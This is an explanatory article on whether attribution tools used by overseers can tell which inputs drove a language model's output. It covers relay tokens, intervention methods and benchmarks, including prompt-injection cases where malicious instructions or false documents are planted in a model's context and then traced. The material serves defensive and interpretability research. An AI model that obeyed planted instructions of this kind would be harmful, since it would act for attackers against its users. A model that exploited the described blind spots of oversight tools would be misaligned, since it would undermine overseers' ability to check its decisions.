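# Attribution and relay tokens: can oversight tools tell which inputs drove a language model's output?

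## What does it mean for information to reach a decision through relay tokens?

Input attribution scores each part of a language model's input by how much it contributed to a given output. A bank that screens loan applications with a model may want to know whether a refusal came from the applicant's income or postcode. An engineer may want to know which of forty documents led an assistant to delete a file. Attribution tools can be wrong about this because information need not stay where it entered the text. The model can copy it into its internal record of another word or a punctuation mark, and retrieve it from there when producing the output. A tool that looks only at the last step then attributes the output to that word or punctuation mark instead of the original source.

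### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a comma. Each token has a numbered position. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model then picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, which Busigin and Pinter (2026) examine in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. A position's state is its vector after a given layer.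 In each layer, a feed-forward network transforms every position's state separately, and attention brings in information from other positions.

Attention is the part that matters for relaying. Each layer contains a number of attention heads working side by side. For a position i, a head compares the state at i with the state at every position j up to and including i, and turns the comparisons into attention weights. An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, with which one position reads from another in one head; the weights of a reading position add up to 1. The head also computes a value vector v from each position's state, and this vector holds the content to move. What the head delivers to position i is the weighted sum

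output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where aᵢⱼ is the weight with which i reads j. Both factors count. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, note that heads sometimes put their weight on a default token when nothing in the text matches what they respond to. The value vector there is small, so a large weight moves very little.

The layer then adds the result to the position's existing state, a step called the residual connection. Each position's state is therefore a running sum of its own token's vector and everything the layers have added since.

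Before the first layer, the state at position 6 describes only token 6 and its position. After the first layer, it also contains information from positions 1 to 5. When position 9 reads position 6 in the second layer, it gets information about token 6 along with whatever position 6 has gathered. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, objected to the common practice of drawing attention as lines between words because the lines connect "mixtures of multiple words". In BERT, the older Google model they studied, a token's own share of its state shrank from layer to layer but usually remained the largest single share.

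A source token is the input token where a piece of information first appears. The decision position is where the model produces the output that someone wants explained. A relay token is a token whose internal state picks up information from a source token and passes it on to later positions. Real models do this even within single words. Busigin and Pinter found that when a word is split into several tokens, the middle ones can relay information to the last.

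### What an overseer wants to know

An attention map is a table or picture of the attention weights between positions, in one head or averaged over several. People usually find the row for the decision position and treat the tokens with the largest weights as the ones that mattered.

A gradient score measures how much the output would change in response to a tiny change in one input token's vector. The simplest version uses the size of the gradient. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the token's vector to estimate how much the token contributed to the output.

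When a model cites sources for its answers, a person or a second model can run a citation check by reading the cited passage and judging whether it supports the claim. The check compares only the claim and the passage, so it needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't examine the computation that produced the answer.

An overseer, meaning anyone who has to answer for what the model does, wants all of these to identify the inputs that actually drove the output. The overseer could then tell whether a decision rested on forbidden grounds, or trace a false statement to the document that introduced it, neither of which is possible with an explanation that only sounds right.

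The field still uses this distinction as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches the process by which the model reached its output. A faithful attribution or citation therefore identifies what the model actually used. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

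An explanation can also help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights, and their accuracy would rise, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and also requires independence, meaning that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

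### The comma example

A model small enough to work through by hand shows how a correct attention map can lead to a false conclusion. It has three positions: a source s, a comma r, and the decision position t. Each state is a single number. At the start s holds 1, and r and t hold 0. There are two layers with one head each, the value of a position is simply its state, and there is no residual connection, so each layer replaces the old states with what the head delivers. The weights are fixed:

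| Layer | Reading position | Weight on s | Weight on r | Weight on t | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | r (the comma) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | t | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | t | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.91 |

In layer 1, the comma's value becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. In layer 2, the decision position gives weight 0.9 to the comma and 0.1 to the source, so the output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91. All of this output comes from the source s, the only nonzero input, but the last layer's attention map assigns 90% to the comma and 10% to the source.

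The map correctly shows that position t read position r with weight 0.9. The mistake is to infer that the model therefore used the token at r, which is a comma. The comma contributes nothing as an input, since replacing it with another token that also holds 0 would leave the output at 0.91, provided the weights stayed the same. But as a relay it carries most of the answer, and wiping its state after layer 1 would cut the output to 0.1.

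Multiplying the weights along each route, then adding the products for routes that start at the same token, recovers the information's origin. The route from s to t through r contributes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The route where s keeps its own value and t reads it in layer 2 adds 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, for a total of 0.91 from s. The comma's own content has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Elhage and colleagues describe two heads chained this way as one "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, built an attribution method on the same multiplication.

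A comma at the top of an attention map looks odd, which gives the reader reason to doubt the map. If the relay were instead the applicant's income and the source were the applicant's postcode, the numbers would be the same, but the reader would lose that warning, because a loan decision based on income is entirely plausible.

### Direct, relayed and total effect

The example also allows exact definitions of what an attribution ought to measure. Each comes with an intervention on the model.

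- **Total effect** is how much the output changes when the source changes and everything downstream may respond. Set s to 0. The comma's state after layer 1 falls to 0 as well, and the output drops from 0.91 to 0. The total effect is 0.91.
- **Direct effect** is the part of the total effect that reaches the decision position without passing through another token. Set s to 0 but hold the comma's state at its old value of 0.9. The output becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81, so the direct effect is 0.10.
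- **Relayed effect** is the part that passes through one or more relay tokens. Leave s at 1, but give the comma the state it would have had if s had been 0. The output becomes 0.1, so the relayed effect is 0.81.

The scheme comes from the general study of cause and effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To find the drug's direct effect, one gives the drug but keeps each patient's aspirin at the dose they would have taken without the drug. To find the indirect effect, one withholds the drug but gives each patient the dose of aspirin they would have taken with it.

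*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies these definitions to transformers, but it measures the effects of model components, such as a whole attention layer at one position, while holding all other components fixed. Under this approach, only components at the output position can have a direct effect, because information from any other position must pass through at least one attention head to get there. This can cause confusion, since the single hop from s to t is direct when counting by tokens but indirect when counting by components.

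In the comma example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect (0.10 + 0.81 = 0.91). Pearl shows that this holds for linear systems but can fail in others. In one of his examples, a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The treatment cures the patient, so the total effect is not zero. But if aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone cures nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero. A language model that acted on a figure only when both the figure and a relayed copy of it reached the decision position would show the same mismatch between the total effect and the sum of its parts. The percentage of the effect that went through relays is therefore well defined in the toy model, but in a real model it depends on what the experimenter holds fixed.

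### What a full-sized model adds

The problem remains when we restore the residual connection. Each layer now adds to the old state, so s holds 2 after layer 1, the comma still holds 0.9, and the output is 0.81 + 0.20 = 1.01. The relay still carries about four fifths of the output, and the last attention map is unchanged.

Treating attention weights as fixed is the bigger simplification. A real head computes its weights from the states, so a relay can change which positions a later head attends to as well as what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues found this in small models with two attention layers. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr Smith" and now reaches "Mr" again. In the first layer, a head at "Smith" has copied in the identity of the token before it. In the second layer, a head at the new "Mr" looks for positions preceded by "Mr", attends to "Smith", and raises the probability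 that "Smith" comes next. The second head's attention map correctly shows that it copied "Smith", but the earlier "Mr" does not stand out in the map, even though the head would have attended elsewhere without it.

The number of possible routes grows with the number of layers. A route has room for one relay in a two-layer model and for 31 in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and any token between the source and the decision position can be a relay. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the set of all indirect routes between two tokens their "runway". They point out that the reading position controls only the direct route. It can give the source itself a low weight, but when it reads an intermediate token, it takes in that token's mixed information as a whole and cannot separate out the source's share.

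The same mixing limits tools that split a head's output by the position it read from. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used such a split to study how models complete sentences like "The Colosseum is in the country of". They considered the split mostly sound for such short prompts, but warned that it may mislead in longer texts, where models may store information on intermediate tokens.

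### Relays in the state and relays in the text

Everything described so far happens within a single pass over a prompt, and the relay is the model's internal state at a token such as the comma. Someone reading the text sees only a comma, and only someone with access to the model's internals can discover that the state there holds anything more.

Text the model has generated can also be a relay. Suppose a model reads a bank statement, writes "the balance is 4,200 euros", and recommends approval some sentences later. The recommendation may draw on the statement, the model's own sentence, or both. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction for generative models in general, between a source token's direct effect on the final prediction and its effect through tokens generated along the way.

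A written relay differs from a comma's state in that anyone can read it and an experimenter can edit it as text. It also avoids the limit on depth, because a generated token goes back in at the first layer, so the information in it passes through all the layers again. But a written relay keeps only what its words express. In the example, it keeps the figure 4,200 but may lose the fact that the figure came from an outdated statement.

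The two kinds also overlap. A generated token has internal states like any other, and while the model processes "4,200", those states can take in information from the bank statement again. The position can then pass on the outdated date along with the figure, although the written sentence mentions only the figure.

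## How can one test which inputs a model used?

To check an attribution, an experimenter changes something in the input or inside the model and measures how the output responds. An input with a high attribution score should have a large effect on the output. But different interventions block different routes from the input to the output, so two sound tests of the same input can give very different results.

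### Four interventions on the comma example

Replacement swaps a source token for another, such as "Rome" for "Paris", and runs the model again. The computation at every later position can change in response, so the change in the output is a total effect. In the comma example, replacing the source's 1 with 0 lowers the output by the full 0.91.

Deletion removes a token or a whole passage from the text. It also measures a total effect, but relative to the shortened text. Deleting a token removes both its content and a place where the model could store information. Replacing the comma with another token that holds 0 changes nothing, but removing its position, with the other weights held fixed, lowers the output to 0.10. A deletion test can therefore give a high score to a token that contributed no information of its own.

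Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. The experimenter first runs the model on a changed text, here with s set to 0, and saves the comma's state after layer 1. The experimenter then runs the model on the original text, but replaces the comma's state after layer 1 with the saved one before the later layers run. The output drops by 0.81, which is the relayed effect. Conversely, copying the comma's original state into the run with s = 0 raises the output from 0 to 0.81.

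Attention knockout blocks one position from reading another in chosen layers. It sets a head's comparison score for that pair of positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight between them zero. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to study how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Blocking t from reading s in layer 2 measures the direct effect. The output drops by only 0.10, because the copy in the comma is still available.

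| Intervention | Output | Drop | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace s by 0 | 0 | 0.91 | Total |
| Delete s | 0 | 0.91 | Total |
| Patch the comma's state from the run with s = 0 | 0.10 | 0.81 | Relayed |
| Block the comma from reading s in layer 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | Relayed |
| Block t from reading s in layer 2 | 0.81 | 0.10 | Direct |

The last row sets one weight to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In a real head, the weights must still add up to 1, so the freed weight would go to the remaining positions. Position t would then read the comma with weight 1, the output would be 0.90, and the drop would shrink to 0.01. Judged by that drop, s would seem unimportant, even though it is the only source of the output.

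Geva and colleagues ran their knockouts on GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 factual prompts per model that the model had completed correctly. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Preventing the last position from reading the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. That figure leaves out any information about the subject that had already moved to the words after it, so it does not measure the subject's total effect.

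### Two passages that state the same fact

Removal tests fail most clearly when the text contains the answer twice. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone asks a model when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage in the context gives the date, and another is a planted instruction to output that same date. Suppose the model always gives the date if it has at least one of these passages, and never without them. Deleting either passage alone then doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out, the test that deletes one passage at a time, scores both at 0.

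Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by trying each passage in combination with every possible set of the others. Let v(R) be the probability of the output when the context contains only the passages in the set R, and let n be the number of passages. The Shapley value of passage i is

φᵢ = Σ_R [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with i) − v(R) ],

where the sum runs over all sets R that do not contain i. The second bracket is what passage i adds to R. The first is the share of all orderings of the passages in which exactly the members of R come before i.

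With two passages, R is either empty or contains the other passage, and each case has weight ½. Adding the first passage raises the output by 1 when R is empty and by 0 when R already contains the second. Its value is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The second passage also gets ½, so the two values add up to the whole output.

Both passages would get equal credit, ½ each, even if the model had copied the date from the planted instruction and ignored the other passage, because these values depend only on what the model outputs in each combination.

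Shapley values can also give the same scores to interchangeable passages and to passages that are useful only together. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, the other that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model has to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. Each passage adds 0 on its own and 1 when the other is present, so both again get ½. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, giving both passages 0 in the *Andor* example and 1 here. An overseer trying to fix a wrong answer needs this distinction to know whether removing one document will be enough.

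The exact calculation covers every possible set of passages, which is infeasible for a context with 200 passages. In practice, people add the passages one by one in a number of random orders and average each passage's contribution across those orders.

### Compensation, unfamiliar text and memory

Removing a component to test a model can itself create something similar to redundancy, because later components can make up for the missing one. This is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated, and they named this the Hydra effect.

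Suppose the decision position in the comma example can adjust its weights. After an experimenter wipes the comma's state, the decision position reads s with weight 0.9 instead of 0.1. The output is then 0.90, a drop of only 0.01, although 0.81 of the output came through the comma in the undisturbed run. If the experimenter holds the weights at their original values, the output drops by 0.81. So a small drop can mean that a relay did nothing, or that the model had another way to get the information.

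Measuring a component's direct contribution to the output carries the opposite risk, that a component with little final effect may look important. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* that later layers can cancel that contribution.

Removal also produces text unlike the model's training data. Sun and colleagues tested a method that replaces one token at a time with a padding token, a filler with no content. Its results varied more across models and datasets than those of the other methods they compared, and they suspect that the unnatural inputs are partly responsible. Deleting whole sentences leaves more natural text, but can change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He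 sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence changes "He" from Charlie to John, so the measured effect combines the loss of a fact about Charlie with the addition of a claim about John.

A model can also answer from memory when a passage is missing. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes a passage of software documentation that correctly states which version of a library supports a command. If the model learned this in training, deleting the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage gets a score near zero, just as an irrelevant passage would.

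Whether that score is wrong depends on the kind of attribution wanted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that caused an output, from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support it. A passage that the model did not rely on should get a low contributive score. But the model may have used the passage in this run and would have answered from memory only if the passage were missing. Deletion cannot tell these cases apart, and neither can the text of the answer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that a model can answer entirely from memory and still match a retrieved document. Their detector looks for traces of earlier exposure to a document in the model's internal states, and does not show which source a particular answer came from.

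### Learning from random removals

ContextCite, from 2024, deletes many passages at once and works out from the results which ones mattered. It usually treats each sentence of the context as a source. For each trial it keeps or drops every source at random, with probability ½, and computes how probable the original response would be given the shortened context. It then fits a linear model:

log-odds of the response ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

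where vᵢ is 1 if source i was kept and 0 if it was dropped. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), replace the probability p because they have no upper or lower bound, which suits a linear fit. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of source i. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. Since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, 32 trials can be enough for a context of 98.

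Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. First, they deleted the highest-scoring sources and recorded how far the log-probability of the response fell. Second, they calculated the linear datamodeling score. For this, they deleted random sets of sources, added up the scores of the sources left after each deletion, and checked whether these sums ranked the deletions in the same order as the actual probabilities. They tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on summarization and question answering. With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradient scores, text similarity and leave-one-out. It also ranked a planted malicious instruction first in more than 95% of cases. But both measures are removal tests, so they have the problems described above.

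The linear form fits badly when many sources repeat the same information. Suppose each of five passages suffices for an answer, and the model is fit to plain probabilities without LASSO's penalty. A passage's weight is then the average probability of the answer with the passage minus the average without it. The answer is certain with the passage, but at least one of the other four is present in 15 of 16 random selections without it, so the weight is only 1/16. The Shapley value would be 1/5. ContextCite anticipates this problem and suggests holding back a few deletions to check the fit. It also notes that the method can miss a source that the model has already restated in its response, because the restatement stays in place during the deletions.

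Each new response costs ContextCite at least 32 extra passes through the model. AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, developed, pays most of the cost once, in advance. It scores a source by a weighted sum of the attention it receives,

score of source i = Σ_h θ_h A_h(i),

where A_h(i) is the attention that the response pays to source i in head h, and θ_h is a learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, AT2 performs 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples and adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict the effects. It removes a source by blocking all reading of it in every layer, so the training signal includes relayed effects.

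Once trained, AT2 can attribute a response without removing any of the input. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each response, which requires many removals. Attributing a response took less than half the time of one pass through the model. Coefficients learned on a general dataset worked nearly as well as ones learned on the task at hand. The tests covered both passages in a prompt and the "thoughts" that a reasoning model writes before its answer.

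The AT2 paper states that attention weights capture only first-order effects and miss interactions between tokens. This is a serious limit for relays. In the comma example, the last head gives 0.1 to the source and 0.9 to the comma, so AT2 would score them at 0.1θ and 0.9θ, and the comma ranks higher for any positive θ. Training on removals can teach AT2 which heads to weight more, but the attention from the decision position to the source doesn't include the route through the comma. The error disappears if the source and comma are in the same sentence and AT2 scores whole sentences.

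### Finding a passage in a long context

When a model reads a long document or a collection of retrieved pages, an overseer may only need to know which passage was responsible for the output. Security researchers work on this problem because an attacker can hide an instruction in that material.

To find the passage that influenced an output, TracLLM divides the context into groups and scores each group with existing methods such as leave-one-out and Shapley values. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them in half, and repeats until each group is a single passage. For the Shapley values, it averages only the largest fifth or so of a group's contributions across random orderings of the groups. Averaging all of them would lower the score of a passage that matters only alongside another, because it adds nothing in orderings where the other comes later. TracLLM then takes each passage's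 highest score from the different methods.

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe a later tool of the same name that uses attention weights instead. They found two reasons why averaging the attention on a whole passage works poorly. First, attention gathers on a few tokens, often full stops, where they suspect the model collects information about the sentence. Second, when several passages call for the same output, attention spreads across them. In the extreme case, where an attention head treats m tokens identically, each can get at most 1/m of its attention. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention. It repeats this for 30 random selections of 40% of the passages, so that competing passages appear together less often.

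A full stop that relays information from its own sentence doesn't cause an error here, because AttnTrace credits the passage that contains both. If a token in one passage relayed information from another, AttnTrace would credit the wrong passage.

In the main comparison, the researchers planted the same malicious instruction five times in long documents and used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the model's output. Recall is the share of planted passages that a method found. The ranges cover three datasets, all with Llama-3.1-8B.

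| Method | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.13–0.18 | 182–464 |
| Shapley values, five random orderings | 0.55–0.63 | 418–1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 trials | 0.60–0.70 | 362–648 |
| AT2 | 0.71–0.76 | 2.5–4 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.77–0.83 | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 0.77–0.84 | 359–645 |
| AttnTrace | 0.78–0.85 | 19–44 |

Leave-one-out fails for the same reason as in the *Andor* example, since four copies of the instruction remain after any one is deleted. The Shapley estimate does poorly because it uses few orderings. In each ordering, only the first copy to appear adds much, so some copies may never get credit. The best recall is about 0.8, partly because an instruction can span two passages, which means there are more than five passages to find. On one dataset, 99% of AttnTrace's picks were correct, but its recall was 0.81.

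The method in the fifth row gives the model one passage at a time and checks whether it still produces the output. It took about five seconds and did almost as well as TracLLM. It works because each planted instruction is enough on its own, and it would fail for the passages about Alice, Bob and Charlie. When the researchers planted two texts that worked only together, TracLLM still found 91–98% of them and AttnTrace found 98–99%.

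AT2 did worse when the attack consisted of false documents in a database instead of instructions. Its recall was 0.61–0.66, compared with 0.75–0.87 for plain averaged attention. AttnTrace suggests that the attention heads that matter may differ between tasks.

The researchers know what they planted in these experiments, which gives them a better standard for judging attributions than the model's sensitivity to deletion. In a related test with three planted copies, the attack succeeded in 77% of cases. Deleting the five passages that AttnTrace picked reduced this to 1%.

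### Tests with known ground truth

Ordinary questions don't include an input planted to cause a particular answer. Sun and colleagues solved this by giving models passages that contradict what the models learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If a model answers "Newport" without the passage and "Ankara" with it, it must have taken "Ankara" from the passage. Adding a second passage that names Calgary makes it possible to tell from the answer which of the two the model used.

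They then tested four kinds of highlight explanation, which mark the input tokens that supposedly mattered. One replaces tokens with padding, one uses gradients, and one shows the attention weights of a single head in the last layer. The fourth, their own MechLight, finds the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer and shows where that head attends. MechLight has an advantage because it uses the rival answer, which an overseer may not know.

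MechLight did best overall, but no method did well. When two passages competed, MechLight's top five highlights removed about 25% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used. Token replacement removed about 18%, and gradients and attention removed less. In long contexts, token replacement and gradients were also biased towards the later passage, while attention and MechLight were biased towards the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not change this.

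Gradients and attention had scored well in Sun and colleagues' removal tests. Their poor results here show that an explanation can pass such tests without identifying the passage that supplied the answer. In a sample of failures on short contexts, the highlights often fell on punctuation or words like "The". Relaying would produce this pattern, but so would attention heads that attend to a default token and move almost no information. The models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

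The method requires a conflict between passage and memory. To study cases where the two agree, Trinh and colleagues built a dataset of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from material they had used to train the model further and three from material they had withheld. They also compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM, ranked passages before and after the extra training. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36–0.43, where 1 means they are identical. Trinh and colleagues count this as a fault in the methods, but a model that has learned a fact may really depend less on the passage. It is harder to dispute their other result, that none of the methods' scores could reliably distinguish new passages from those whose content the model had learned.

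Researchers can also use known influence to check a model's own report of which inputs it used. *Did the Model Use That?*, from October 2026, asks a model to list the pieces of information it relied on and compares the list with their measured influence. An omission is an influential piece that the model leaves out, and a false attribution is a listed piece that had no influence. The paper scores the two errors so that a model gets 0.50 if it always lists everything, never lists anything, or lists at random.

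## How much do language models relay information through other tokens?

Any transformer with two or more layers can relay information through other tokens, but experiments show that how much it does so varies widely by task. In some tasks, a relay carries about as much of the effect as the source's own words. In others, information goes directly from the source to the decision position.

### Sentiment stored at punctuation

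The best-known early evidence concerns commas and full stops. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how models from two openly available families, GPT-2 and Pythia, judge whether a text is positive or negative. The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters.

In the simplest task, a short film review contains two positive or two negative words and ends with "Conclusion: This movie is". In the smallest GPT-2, the last position read the two sentiment words directly. Several attention heads had also copied the sentiment to the word "movie" just before the end, and the last position read it there too. In this pattern, which Tigges and colleagues named the summarization motif, the model gathers information about a phrase at a token with no sentiment of its own, such as a comma, a full stop or a repeated noun, and later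 positions read it from there.

In a harder task, one person loves parties and another hates them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with "John feels very". Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could complete such stories. In this model, information went through two relays in a row. Some heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties," and moved information from it to the second "John" and to "feels", where later heads read it.

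To measure the commas' share, Tigges and colleagues compared the logits of "excited" and "nervous". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. They then patched in value vectors from a story with the opposite preferences.

| Value vectors patched | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrases, including the commas | 75% |
| Words before the commas, with the commas held at their old values | 38% |
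| Commas only | 37% |

The two parts add up to the whole, as in the comma example, so about half of the measured effect went through the commas. The other half may also have travelled indirectly, because the second "John" and "feels" could still pick up information from the words of the phrase and relay it.

In these experiments, Tigges and colleagues froze the attention weights at their values from the undisturbed run. Patching only the comma creates a conflict, because its state now indicates that John loves parties while the words before it still include "hates". An attention head could then shift its attention from the comma to those words, and this self-repair would make the comma look unimportant. Freezing the weights prevents this, but it also excludes any effect a relay has on where later heads attend, so the 37% covers only the content that moved along fixed connections.

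Punctuation mattered more, relative to the phrase before it, when more text followed. The researchers put a full stop after each statement of preference and then inserted irrelevant text, for example about John's red hat. They divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them. This ratio was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The full stops may have gained influence, or the phrases may have lost it. Distance isn't the only factor, since in the first experiment, which had no filler, patching the commas had as much effect as patching their phrases.

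The effect also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues had found a direction in the model's vectors that tracks sentiment, so they could delete the sentiment from a state and leave the rest. They used reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B had classified correctly, without selecting for commas that followed emotional phrases. Deleting the sentiment at every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Deleting it only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much. The logit difference fell by 71% in the first case and 18% in the second, so by that measure the commas account for about a quarter of the effect.

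A later paper, *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), suggests that models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. Researchers set the states of chosen tokens to zero and checked whether the model could still answer a question. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, it could do so with almost nothing left except the full stops and question marks, and it did very badly without them. For a DeepSeek model, punctuation was enough in the first and last layers, but necessary only in the first. For Google's Gemma, punctuation was enough in three layers but not necessary in any of them, so whatever information it held there was also available elsewhere. Zeroing nearly every state is drastic, and a model may fail for reasons unrelated to relaying. Even so, these differences make it unsafe to assume that a newer model uses full stops the way GPT-2 does.

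### Facts about a subject

Experiments on factual recall found a larger role for direct reading, at least in short prompts. Knockout experiments by Geva and colleagues showed that the last position draws on the subject's tokens. They also examined what the model had stored at each position. They converted the state at a position into scores for every token in the vocabulary, then counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50% at the subject's last token in the upper layers. It was much lower at the subject's first token, the word after the subject, and the end of the prompt.

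The model relays information over a very short distance when it combines the tokens of a name. It splits "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and only the last token can attend to the other three. An attribution to "nea" does little harm, because a reader will still recognize the name. Most of the facts that build up at "nea" come from the model's early feed-forward layers and appear nowhere in the prompt.

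The last position can also read an answer directly from the prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J false statements such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital. They blocked the last position from reading one part of the prompt at a time. When the model answered "Paris" from memory, blocking it from reading "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, so the direct connection to "Rome" had been making "Paris" less likely. The experiment blocked only connections into the last position, so it shows that a direct route exists but doesn't measure how much information travels by other routes.

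Chughtai and colleagues found relaying in the same kind of task. Their prompts consist of a subject, such as "Michael Jordan", and a relation, such as "plays the sport of". Pythia 2.8B has heads that read only the relation and promote sports in general. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a prompt about another athlete did not reduce performance on average, so the outputs seemed to hold nothing specific to the subject.

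In the larger Pythia 6.9B, by contrast, one head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only the relation. The researchers suspected that an earlier head had copied facts about the athlete to the word "sport", which they call subject-to-relation propagation. When they blocked the relation's tokens from reading the subject, the head went back to promoting the same set of sports for every athlete. A tool that splits the head's output by position would credit "basketball" to the relation, although the information that singled out basketball came from the name.

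The size of the effect is less clear. In another test, Chughtai and colleagues used heads that read both the subject and the relation. They blocked every relation token except the last from reading the subject, then recorded where the correct answer ranked in the part of each head's output that came from the relation. Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, the rank worsened by an average of 167 places. But nearly all of this came from one combination, in which the correct answer ranked below 22,000th even before the blocking. Without that combination, the average is 9 places. The rank worsened in 11 of the 18 combinations, improved in three and stayed the same in four.

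Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits. Two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a trend, but we can't assume that a larger model doesn't relay information just because a small one doesn't. Their warning about splitting outputs by position in longer texts also applies here.

### Questions that need an intermediate answer

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first work out that the performer is John Lennon and then recall that his spouse is Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied where the intermediate answer, John Lennon, appears in six models. The largest, LLaMA 3 70B, is about 25 times the size of the largest model in the sentiment experiments.

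The researchers copied the model's state at "Imagine" into a second prompt, which leads the model to describe whatever person or thing the state represents. For two-step questions that the models answered correctly, the description named the intermediate answer in 46–75% of cases, depending on the model. In LLaMA 3 70B, the description first named the intermediate answer around layer 27 of 80 on average. The same method recovered the final answer from the last position in 71–86% of cases.

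The token "Imagine" is thus a relay for the words before it. Its state combines "the performer of" with the song title to produce Lennon's name, which does not appear in the prompt. An attribution that credits only "Imagine" would miss the contribution of "performer", which makes Lennon relevant.

Biran and colleagues also looked for signs that the information had moved from "Imagine" to the last position, and found them in 78–97% of correctly answered questions. A question counted if any one of three methods detected a signal. One method blocked the connection and checked whether the model still answered correctly. The other two only decoded what the last position contained, which doesn't prove that the model used it. The percentages therefore measure how often the route left a trace, and how much the answers depended on it remains unknown.

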